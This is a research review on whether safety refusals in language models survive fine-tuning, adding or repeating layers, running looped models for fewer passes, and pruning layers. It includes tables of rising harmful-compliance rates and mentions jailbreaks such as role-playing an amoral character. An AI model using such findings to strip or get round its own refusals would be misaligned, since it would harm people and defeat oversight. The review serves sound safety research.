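Refusal can fade even when the software works correctly. The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used sets of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and asked GPT-4 to score the responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses with the worst score, a strict measure of harmful compliance.

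| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with the officially recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally damaged safety more. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered the rate only to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%).

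Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Training on harmful examples reduced safety more.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for why further training weakens safety, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, and that later training easily moves a model back towards the behaviour it learned in its much longer pretraining. Recognising harmful requests also seems to be separate from refusing them. In audio language models, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds that harmless training suppresses refusal but leaves the detection of harmful requests intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026)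 argues that such training disrupts a refusal mechanism on the output side of the network, and that this explains why refusal is easily lost but recoverable. If that is right, a probe that detects harmful requests could still work in an enlarged model that no longer refuses them.

### Does freezing the old layers help?

An enlarged network can be trained further by updating only its new parts. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) added one block after every four in Llama 2, taking the model from 32 blocks to 40, and trained only the eight new blocks on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 13.05 to 28.66. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 46.87 to 47.88, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, barely changed (38.76 to 39.04). CodeLLaMA, a version of Llama 2 trained on code with all its layers updated, scored only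 31.12 on MMLU.

This is decent evidence that freezing protects knowledge, but not evidence about refusal, because the parent was the base version of Llama 2, which hadn't had safety training, and the developers didn't test refusal afterwards.

Training the new blocks could weaken safety even if the original blocks stay frozen. A frozen block still computes the same function, but its input changes when a trained block earlier in the stack alters the residual stream. In *LLaMA Pro* the last block is new, so it could learn to cancel a vector from the frozen blocks that would otherwise lead to a refusal.

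Evidence from LoRA supports the same conclusion. This fine-tuning method freezes all the original weights and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them. *LLaMA Pro* compared ways of teaching a model legal text and found that LoRA preserved general language ability best, with an average score of 58.15, compared with 56.70 for adding eight blocks and 55.01 for retraining every weight. Yet *SaLoRA* (2025) finds that LoRA weakened safety in every model tested, even with no harmful content in the training data. The loss of safety after maths training in *RefusalGuard* also came from LoRA. The comparison is indirect, since LoRA alters the computation inside each layer and added blocks don't, but it shows that a model can keep its old weights and most of its knowledge and still lose refusals.

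Freezing whole layers has had mixed results. It worked well against one tiny dataset in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples, devised by Qi and colleagues, that teach a model to act as an "absolutely obedient agent". The jailbreak rate afterwards was 99.80% with no layers frozen, 79.61% with the bottom three frozen and 1.15% with the bottom six frozen.

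*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports a less encouraging result for training on openly harmful examples. Freezing the layers up to the depth where refusal seemed to be located helped four of six models when there were few such examples. With a hundred, refusal fell to nearly zero in all six. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the first 18 layers moved the damage from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Harmful examples are a much harsher test than code or mathematics, so freezing may work better in ordinary use. Still, training damaged refusal despite the frozen layers, and adding blocks throughout a network would create many more places where such damage could occur.

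### Ten months of enlargement and retraining

The longest-running example of a network being enlarged and then trained further is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the game and the developers' code kept changing during the ten months of training. Instead of starting again each time, the developers altered the network and continued training, a process they called surgery.

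Berner and colleagues performed more than twenty surgeries on their network. Most let it handle new items or information, but one doubled the width of its main layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, which increased the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. That layer was recurrent (it fed its own state back into itself), and they found no way to enlarge it that would preserve the network's behaviour exactly and also let the new units learn different things. They gave the new weights small random values, as large as possible without a noticeable drop in playing skill. After each surgery they kept the learning rate at zero for several hours so that the training software's running averages could adjust before any weight changed.

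The team later trained a fresh network, called Rerun, using the final design from the start. Rerun used about 20% of the computation that OpenAI Five had used and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Surgery may not have caused the difference, because Rerun also avoided months of changing rules and experimental settings and benefited from what the team had learned. But OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill, so matching the parent's skill at each surgery did not ensure the best final result.

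The team also left 128 learned numbers from an abandoned experiment in the network, because surgery couldn't easily remove parts. They later discovered by accident that setting these numbers to zero made the network win about 55% of games against its unaltered self. Months of training hadn't corrected the fault. OpenAI Five had no refusal behaviour, but a language model enlarged over many stages could plausibly keep an unwanted habit in the same way.

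### Grow first, or align first?

A developer can enlarge a base model, train it, and give it safety training at the end. *LLaMA Pro* followed roughly this order, with general instruction tuning of all 40 blocks as the last step. A developer can also enlarge a model that already refuses harmful requests and then train it on new material. No study found in the search compared the two orders for safety, so what follows is inference.

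Growing the network before safety training looks safer, because the safety training then acts on the finished network, including the new blocks, and no large training run follows that could undo it. However, safety training takes more compute at the larger size, and the developer can't rely on tests of the smaller model.

Growing an aligned model gives a network that refuses harmful requests before any further training, which is useful if someone will deploy it unchanged. But the training that makes growth worthwhile can be very long. *LLaMA Pro* used 80 billion tokens to train its new blocks and only about 80 million for instruction tuning. If one pass through a set of everyday instructions can raise harmful compliance from 0.3% to 16.1%, refusal is unlikely to survive 80 billion tokens of training intact. The developer would probably have to repeat the safety training anyway.

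A direct test would take two copies of a safety-trained model, enlarge one without changing its outputs, and then train both on the same harmless data. Comparing their refusal gaps during training would separate the effect of the added capacity from that of the training. Training a third copy, enlarged the same way but with its original layers frozen, would show whether freezing protects refusal as well as knowledge.

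## What happens when layers are repeated, or run fewer or more times?

Repeating a trained layer usually changes a network's output, so the proof that exact growth preserves refusal doesn't apply. A non-exhaustive search found no study that measured refusal before and after repeating layers in an ordinary language model. The closest evidence comes from looped models, which run the same layers several times by design. When researchers halved the number of loops in two small looped models, maths scores fell by about a tenth, but the models gave real help with harmful requests three to five times as often.

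### Why a second pass changes the result

Write *F*(*x*) for what a block adds to the state *x*. If a copy of the block comes next, it receives the new state *y* and adds to it again:

$$y = x + F(x), \qquad z = y + F(y)$$

The copy leaves the state unchanged only if *F*(*y*) is zero. Ordinary training does nothing to make it zero, because the original block never processes its own output.

Suppose a state is a single number and a block turns 2 into 3. If the block adds half of whatever it receives, a second pass gives 4.5. If it moves every state to 3, a second pass changes nothing. Both blocks turn 2 into 3, but only the second can be repeated without changing the result. When repetition does change the state, the layers after the copy may receive one unlike any they received in training. Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025), in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, add that neurons in the same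 position in neighbouring layers may do different jobs, so a copied layer can work poorly in its new position.

A repeated block could therefore push the state further towards refusal or further away from it, and the equations don't settle which.

Developers can limit the disturbance by copying the layers that change the state least. They measure the change with cosine similarity, which is 1 when a layer's input and output point in the same direction. *Yi* (2024) describes deepening a 32-layer model to 48 layers by copying 16 middle layers, with little loss of performance before any further training. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a model whose layers 7 to 29 had similarities close to 1.

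Both results concern benchmark scores. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.99, the part of the output perpendicular to the input is 14% of the output's length. If refusal depends on a small part of the state, repeating layers could therefore change refusal while the similarity stayed near 1.

### SOLAR's stacked layers

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, introduced the name depth up-scaling for copying and restacking layers and then training the result. They started with two copies of Mistral 7B, a base model with 32 layers. They cut the last eight layers from the first copy and the first eight from the second, then joined what was left. The 48 layers run in this order:

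$$1, 2, \ldots, 24, \; 9, 10, \ldots, 32$$

The trouble starts where the two copies join, because layer 9 normally follows layer 8 but its second copy follows layer 24. Running all 32 layers twice would have created a worse mismatch, because layer 1, which normally takes freshly converted tokens as input, would have followed layer 32, whose output is ready for predicting the next token. Kim and colleagues argue that the smaller mismatch is easier to correct with further training.

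Joining the copies lowered SOLAR's performance, but it recovered quickly during further pretraining. Before instruction tuning and preference alignment, SOLAR averaged 66.04 on six benchmarks, against 60.97 for Mistral 7B. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra layers from that of the extra training.

One of the six benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The parent model, Mistral 7B, scored 42.15 and the deepened model scored 45.04. Instruction tuning then raised the score to about 58 and preference tuning to about 72, so most of the improvement came from training after the stacking. None of the six benchmarks contains harmful requests, and the parent was a base model with little trained refusal to lose.

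Recovery isn't always quick. *LESA* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied SOLAR's recipe to Llama3-8B and trained the result on Wikipedia text. Its average benchmark score was 47.86, against 62.67 for a model grown by LLaMA Pro's method of inserting blocks that initially add zero. The gap of about 15 points is hard to dismiss, even though Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and trained for far less time than a commercial developer would.

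In *JAI-1*, Rutherford, Karnjanaekarin and colleagues (2025) found that early training was unstable when they used the recipe to enlarge phi-3-medium from 40 layers to 64. They switched to repeating groups of four middle layers in place and added connections that carried each group's usual input to its copy.

### Repeating layers without training

Some models improve when layers are repeated, even without further training. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, David Noel Ng (dnhkng) duplicated seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without changing any weights. The resulting model took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, in mid-2024.

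The later work used Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. dnhkng tried thousands of layer arrangements on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 questions about emotions in social situations, then retested 397 of them on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenarios. Repeating layer 33 alone raised the arithmetic score by 1.8 points out of 100 and the emotional score by 9.5. Repeating layers 26 to 33 raised the scores by 2.8 and 10.1 points. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because dnhkng used the same retest scores to choose the best arrangements.

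Repeating a layer can also help one ability and hurt another. In the first round of tests, running layer 27 twice raised the emotional score by 1.3 points and lowered the arithmetic score by 4.1, though 16 questions is too few to trust either figure.

dnhkng's explanation resembles the reasoning behind cosine similarity. The middle layers seem to work in a common internal format, whatever the language of the text, so a block can accept its own output. The first and last layers convert into and out of that format, and repeating them usually does damage.

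Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found instead that duplicating the first layers once or twice often helped, with or without fine-tuning. They copied only the attention part of each layer, which may explain the difference. Their summary of the results reports gains across language tasks but mentions no safety tests. The tests of Qwen3.5-27B covered arithmetic and emotional judgement, neither of which involves refusing requests.

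### Models built to repeat

Unlike these, a looped model is trained with the repetition. It runs one block, or a stack of blocks, several times before predicting a token, feeding the output of each pass into the next. The operator chooses the number of loops at run time and can lower it to save computation without changing any weights.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built the Ouro models this way. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and normally runs them four times. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers. Both sizes also come in a "Thinking" version with extra training in reasoning. Huginn-0125, from another group, repeats only a middle section, which ran an average of 32 times in training.

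Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, tested how refusal changes when an operator lowers the loop count. They used 260 harmful prompts from three public sets and 200 harmless ones. Half of the harmless prompts matched harmful ones by topic, so a model couldn't score well just by avoiding certain subjects. A separate model, aided by a check for stock phrases, graded each answer for harm and refusal. They measured ability with 120 school-level maths problems from GSM8K.

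Running a model for fewer loops can produce broken text, which a grader may mistake for help. Azizi and colleagues therefore discarded an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. The filter kept at least 92% of the Ouro answers at full depth.

They measured refusal in four ways. In the first, the model answered normally. In the second, they cut off its reasoning and forced it to answer, because some models used their whole token allowance on reasoning. In the third, they cut each prompt's answers to the same length at every depth. In the fourth, they compared the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a fixed refusal, without having the model write anything.

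### Fewer loops, more harmful help

The table gives the results for three Ouro models. The safety figures count only answers that passed the filter.

| Model | Loops | Answers kept | Maths | Refusal gap (points) | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 92.3% | 78.3% | 73.7 | 7.9% |
| | 2 | 88.1% | 70.0% | 56.5 | 23.6% |
| | 1 | 58.5% | 43.3% | 26.4 | 27.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 100% | 77.5% | 82.7 | 3.8% |
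| | 2 | 99.2% | 69.2% | 64.4 | 20.5% |
| | 1 | 37.7% | 30.8% | 13.3 | 62.2% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 100% | 80.0% | 83.4 | 3.5% |
| | 2 | 100% | 78.3% | 80.1 | 5.4% |
| | 1 | 96.2% | 51.7% | 46.3 | 34.4% |

With half its usual loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking solved about ten fewer maths problems, down from 93. The number of harmful requests it helped with rose from about 10 to about 53. Almost every answer passed the filter for broken text, so broken text can't explain the rise. A larger grading model gave lower rates of harmful compliance but a similar rise, from 2.7% to 16.3%.

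Halving the number of loops in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to two hardly changed its safety. It became much less safe only at one loop, where its maths score also fell steeply. The risk of moderately reducing the number of loops therefore depends on the model.

At two or more loops, the three measurements based on written answers gave refusal gaps within 3.5 points of each other. The fourth, which tested which of two sentences a model preferred, gave mixed results across models. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking preferred the complying sentence on 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and 77.0% at one loop, while its preference on harmless prompts barely changed. Ouro-1.4B showed a smaller shift, and only in how strongly it preferred one sentence to the other, while Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no shift.

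Azizi and colleagues also conclude that refusal fades faster than ability, but the evidence for this is weaker. At one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its maths score, a difference of 24 points (95% interval 5 to 43). The difference was 19 points for Ouro-1.4B and 9 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, but both intervals include zero, so only one of the three models clearly lost refusal faster than maths. The rise in harmful compliance doesn't depend on this comparison.

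Jailbreaks also worked better on the shallower network. In a smaller set of tests, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking helped with 8.0% of plain harmful requests at full depth and 44.7% when it ran only one loop. Asking it to answer as an amoral fictional character raised these rates to 71.7% and 83.0%, respectively.

### The model detects harm but does not refuse

The shallow models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests. Azizi and colleagues trained a probe on the state after each loop and measured how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the probe scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four.

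The refusal direction did change. After one loop of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, its cosine similarity with the direction at full depth was only 0.486. Azizi and colleagues infer that the early state contains the information about harm, but not in the form that later produces a refusal. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which kept more of its refusal behaviour, the similarity was 0.842 after one loop.

Deleting the refusal direction from Ouro-1.4B's state at full depth cut its refusal rate from 95% to 13%. The same deletion cut the rate only from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Much of the refusal in those two models must therefore have another basis. Adding the direction back after one loop substantially widened the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. In the other two models, it raised both refusal rates by similar amounts.

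Ouro has an exit gate, a small trained component that stops the loops when more of them seem unlikely to help. Azizi and colleagues count it as a failed remedy because it spends almost the same number of loops on harmful and harmless prompts. But their results suggest that on Ouro-1.4B it preserved more of the refusal gap than a fixed cut would. At its earliest-stopping setting, the gate used 46% of the full computation and kept a gap of 70.3 points before filtering, compared with an estimated 46.6 for a fixed cut to the same computation. In the two Thinking models, the gate did about as well as a fixed cut.

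### Safety training at random depths

Standard safety training corrects only the answer the model gives after its last loop. Azizi and colleagues tried correcting the answer it would give after a loop chosen at random for each training example. They fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B both ways with LoRA, on 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals and 1,200 ordinary examples. The table shows averages over three training runs for each method.

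| Safety training | Over-refusal, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 1 loop (points) | Harmful compliance, 1 loop | Maths, 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.0% | 26.4 | 27.0% | 78.3% |
| Last loop only | 89.9% | 6.6 | 2.9% | 78.9% |
| Random loop | 54.9% | 43.0 | 1.3% | 75.0% |

After either kind of training, the model almost never helped with harmful requests when run for one loop. Models trained on the last loop achieved this by refusing almost everything. Training at random depths left the model much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and all three runs trained this way did better than any run trained on the last loop. Even so, it refused more than half of harmless requests at one loop, which few users would accept. The full-depth maths score fell by four problems out of 120, too few to show a real decline.

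Random-depth training also lowered harmful compliance in Huginn. With standard training, compliance was 3.1% at 32 loops and 19.4% at four. With random-depth training, it was at most 4.0% at every depth tested. But the refusal gap at four loops was 37.9 points, lower than the 45.3 points from standard training, and at one loop it was almost zero. Random-depth training therefore made Huginn less harmful when run with few loops, but no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

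### More loops than in training

Adding loops to a looped model is closer to copying layers, because it runs trained weights more often than usual. Zhu and colleagues ran Ouro for up to eight loops and tested it on 330 harmful requests. The answers kept getting less harmful after the fourth loop, even as benchmark scores fell. Ouro-1.4B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, dropped from 67.45 at four loops to 64.49 at eight.

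That is weak evidence that extra loops improve refusal. The safety test did not measure over-refusal or filter out broken text, so a model that wrote less usable answers would also have looked safer. The weights had also received some training with extra loops, because pretraining used eight loops for the first three trillion tokens.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, also found that the base Ouro models work best at about four loops. They measured how often each loop correctly predicted the next token of a prompt, and Ouro-1.4B's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.0% when they ran two extra loops.

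They also measured whether the state settles, meaning that later loops change it much less than early ones. It settled for 93–96% of tokens in Ouro-2.6B but only 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B. On a set of olympiad problems, the score of Ouro-2.6B's Thinking version fell from 76.44 at four loops to 39.26 at eight. By the equation at the start of this section, another pass should have little effect on a settled state, but small changes may have added up over a long chain of reasoning.

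### Do these results apply to copied layers?

Findings from looped models apply only loosely to ordinary models with copied layers, because a looped block has learned to process its own output and a copied layer hasn't. The clearest safety result for looped models also comes from removing passes, whereas copying layers adds them.

Zhu and colleagues made Ouro-2.6B's 48 layers by duplicating 24 layers partway through pretraining. They found the change unusually smooth and attribute this to the looped design. But they then trained the model on more than four trillion further tokens, so we can't tell from the finished model's refusals what effect the copying had.

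A developer who repeats layers still can't rely on benchmarks or an old probe to check refusal. In the smaller looped models, benchmark scores and probe performance stayed fairly high at two loops while harmful compliance rose sharply. But abilities may not fail in the same order in other settings. When Azizi and colleagues removed one or two layers from ordinary Qwen models, the models kept more of their refusal gap than of their maths score.

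## Does refusal survive the removal of whole layers?

Refusal survives only in part. When researchers removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small chat models, refusal of unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. Healing, a short training run that repairs a pruned network, can restore refusal, but the result depends on how many examples of refusal the training data contains.

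### How developers choose the layers

A layer that hardly changes the residual stream looks like a good one to cut. *ShortGPT* (2024) turned this idea into a score called Block Influence. If *x* is a token's state on its way into a layer and *y* is its state on the way out, then

$$\text{Block Influence} = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, and the average covers all the tokens in a sample text, called calibration text. The developer scores every layer this way and deletes the ones with the lowest scores.

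Suppose three layers each receive the state (3, 4). The first turns it into (4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 24/25 with the input, so the layer's Block Influence score is 0.04. The second turns it into (4, −3), at a right angle to the input, and scores 1. The third turns it into (6, 8) and scores 0, because the direction hasn't changed and Block Influence ignores length. A developer using these scores would delete the third layer first, even though it doubles the length of the state, which halves the relative weight of anything later layers add.

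*Ghosted Layers* (2026) describes two alternatives. One deletes each layer in turn, measures how much worse the model predicts text, and removes the layers whose deletion does the least damage. The other removes the unbroken run of layers across which the state changes least. According to *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), Block Influence needs one pass through the calibration text, while testing each deletion needs one pass per layer plus one for the intact model.

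### Why a low score can mislead

Block Influence is an average, and harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so a layer that reacts strongly to them can still have a low overall score. For example, a layer might score 0.01 on ordinary tokens and 0.5 on tokens from harmful requests. If one token in a thousand comes from a harmful request, the layer's overall score is about 0.0105. A developer who removes the lowest-scoring layers would delete it before a layer that scores 0.02 on every token.

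A small change can also matter because later layers amplify it. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved that removing a transformer's lowest-scoring layer can reduce its accuracy on a dataset from perfect to zero. Their proof constructs a worst case, but they found a milder effect in OLMo, a real model, where removing layer 16 cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets despite the layer's very low score.

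They also found that a layer's importance depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths instructions and about 1% on a set of coding instructions. They didn't test refusal, but a layer could plausibly be vital for refusal and nearly useless for both of those tasks. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence of this. It found that chat models depended on certain early layers to refuse harmful requests, while almost none of the later ones mattered.

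The choice of calibration text can change which layers are removed. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), calibrating on maths problems tended to rank the early layers of Qwen3-8B first for removal, while general text favoured removing middle and later ones. The order for Llama-3.1-8B was stable with either kind of text. A developer could therefore add harmful requests to the calibration text and hope that the score identifies the layers that handle them. Refusal still fell in the study of small models described next, which included such requests in its calibration text.

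### What four small models lost

Dhoka and colleagues pruned four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They calculated Block Influence on 126 examples, a sixth of which came from a safety set that mixed harmful and ordinary requests. They never removed the first layer. They varied the number of layers they removed to keep the damage measurable. Removing four of Llama's 16 layers had left five of six abilities no better than chance, so they removed only two.

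The refusal test used 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. The table gives the refusal gap, which can be calculated from the published scores to within a point or two, and the share of its original maths and function-calling scores that each model kept. Function calling means requesting an action from a piece of software, using the right function name and inputs.

| Model | Layers removed | Refusal gap before (points) | Refusal gap after | Maths kept | Function calling kept |
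|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 66 | 25 | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 46 | 17 | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 48 | 14 | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 70 | 45 | 2% | 4% |

All four models became worse at telling unsafe prompts from harmless ones. They also refused unsafe prompts less often, so added caution doesn't explain the decline. The cuts differ in size, so the table can't show which family is most fragile.

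Maths and function calling collapsed far more completely than refusal. Maths also fell further than refusal in the Qwen models that Azizi and colleagues shortened, but not in some of their looped models. A developer who prunes whole layers would therefore probably notice the broken maths before the missing refusals. Removing just four of Qwen's 28 layers cut function calling and maths to about zero. Llama with one layer removed kept at least 75% of every score except maths, which fell to 35%.

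Some of the answers that replaced refusals may be broken text, since the pruned Qwen didn't produce a single readable function call. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals but didn't judge whether the other answers were harmful, so their results show that refusal fell, but not how much harmful compliance rose.

### Why safety looked sturdier than it was

At first sight the pruned models kept 75–85% of their safety, which looks good beside maths. That figure comes from a balanced score, the average of the refusal rate *R* on unsafe prompts and the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. If *O* is over-refusal, the score is

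$$S = \frac{R + (1 - O)}{2}$$

A model scores 0.5 whether it refuses everything or nothing. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and measuring from zero overstates its ability to do so.

Dhoka and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting 0.5 from the scores before and after pruning. Qwen's score fell from 0.73 to about 0.584. The plain ratio is 0.80, but the corrected one is

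$$\frac{0.584 - 0.5}{0.73 - 0.5} \approx 0.37$$

Because *S* − 0.5 equals half the refusal gap, the corrected figure is the share of the refusal gap that survived. It ranges from 29% for SmolLM2 to 64% for OLMo, well below the uncorrected figures but above those for maths and function calling in every model.

General knowledge shrinks in the same way when scores are corrected for guessing. The pruned Llama appeared to keep 76% of the original's MMLU score, but this was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The unpruned Llama scored only seven points above chance, so this result is fragile.

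### Healing restores what the data contains

For healing, Dhoka and colleagues assembled six sets of training examples, one for general use and one for each of five skills, including safety. The unpruned model wrote the answers, an approach that *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models* (2024) had already used on pruned models. Most runs applied LoRA to every remaining layer and trained on one million tokens of text.

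When each set supplied a sixth of the tokens, all four models returned to within about seven points of their parent's refusal gap. Maths recovered to only 15–38% of its original score, and to only 29–58% even with 4.48 million tokens. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also concludes that reasoning recovers much less than classification after layer removal. Refusal appears easier to teach again, at least on prompts like those in the healing data.

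The share of safety examples made a large difference for Qwen. The unpruned model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Each healing run below used one million tokens, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Share of safety data in healing | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap (points) |
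|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | none used | 97% | 51% | 46 |
| Healed, six equal shares | 17% | about 99% | 59% | about 40 |
| Healed, shares set by damage | about 5% | about 68% | 9% | about 59 |
| Healed, no safety data | 0% | 50% | 6% | 44 |

With equal shares, healing restored the parent's over-refusal along with its useful refusals, because the model had learned from the parent's answers. More training hardly changed the over-refusal rate, which was still 52% after 4.48 million tokens.

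After healing without safety data, refusal of unsafe prompts stayed at 50%, compared with 97% in the original model, while refusal of safe prompts was 6%, compared with 51%. Because both rates were lower by similar amounts, the gap between them was 44 points, close to the original 46, and the balanced score was 99% of the original. A developer who looked only at the gap or the balanced score would think that nothing had changed. Whether the healed model is better depends on whether, for its intended use, answering more harmless questions matters more than refusing dangerous ones.

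The gap was widest when the skills that pruning hurt most were given the most data, which left little for safety. The 5% in the table assumes that damage on the questions used to set the shares resembled damage on the final test. Recommending that figure generally would be rash, because the mixtures also differed in their other ingredients, and the same change of method lowered over-refusal by only one to four points in the other three families.

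Healing on harmless data might also do damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training every weight of an unpruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 everyday examples raised harmful compliance from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, compliance was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. Ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance back to zero after the 100-example training. That is encouraging for healing, but those models still had all their layers, and a low compliance rate can hide a rise in over-refusal. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports a case in which ordinary fine-tuning alone raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2.8% to 15.6%, while refusal of harmful prompts reached 100%.

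### The fault in the refusal counter

The refusal counter that Dhoka and colleagues used did not at first recognise curly apostrophes, which made Llama look less safe than it was. They corrected the counter and rescored every safety result. In some of their experiments, however, a program chose the healing mixture from 21 short trial runs, and it had already chosen Llama's mixtures using the faulty scores. Llama's results from those experiments are counted correctly, but the healing might have been different without the fault.

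One of the researchers also labelled 240 answers by hand, without seeing which model had written them. The corrected counter agreed with 92% of these labels. It found 88% of the refusals, so it still undercounts them somewhat. An error of that size can't explain a fall from 97% to below 51%, but it could affect the smaller differences between healing runs. The limited number of prompts could also affect them, because it leaves a margin of error of about ten points on each model's score.

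### Evidence from an 8-billion-parameter model

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested several versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that run fewer layers. One used *ShortGPT*'s method to remove eight of the 32 layers. Another, LaCo, merged some layers, leaving 24. A third, FlexiDepth, keeps all the layers but skips some of the later ones for particular tokens, replacing them with small trained modules. A separate model graded the answers to plain harmful requests from HarmBench and disguised ones from WildJailbreak.

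| Version | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 4% | 8% | 4% | 70% |
| 24 layers, *ShortGPT* | 70% | 60% | 77% | 2% |
| 24 layers, LaCo | 21% | 42% | 46% | 3% |
| Token-by-token skipping, FlexiDepth | 12% | 42% | 12% | 66% |

The two 24-layer models gave more unsafe answers and also refused more harmless prompts. The exact rates don't mean much, because 98% of the ShortGPT model's answers and 89% of the LaCo model's on WildJailbreak fell into repetitive loops, and both models had lost nearly all their maths ability. Li and Harris report no healing for either model. The results confirm that removing a quarter of the layers can badly damage a larger model too, but they don't show how a healed one would behave.

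FlexiDepth is more worrying because the model keeps most of its ability. It lost under five points on maths and looped in only 4% of its WildJailbreak answers, yet unsafe answers there rose fivefold. Skipping layers for some tokens is a gentler change than deleting them permanently, so this is only indirect evidence about pruning. But it does show that a model of this size can run with fewer layers and remain capable while becoming much easier to jailbreak.

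Most of the harm came from skipping layers while the model processed the prompt. When Li and Harris restored every layer for the prompt and skipped layers only during generation, unsafe answers to WildJailbreak fell from about 42% to 10%, although over-refusal on XSTest rose from 12% to 28%. Restoring the layers only during generation left unsafe answers at 36%.

As in the looped models, the network could detect danger and still not refuse. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance. Yet in six cases, including a request for a fake news report about a government disaster, skipping one layer after layer 16 turned a refusal into harmful help. Another 170 refusals withstood the same kind of change, so most didn't depend on a single layer.

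Li and Harris then trained a version that chose which layers to skip partly by whether the resulting answers were safe. It gave unsafe answers to 30% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 8% for the full model, and refused 4% of harmless XSTest prompts. Both rates were lower than FlexiDepth's, so the choice of layers matters as well as the number skipped.

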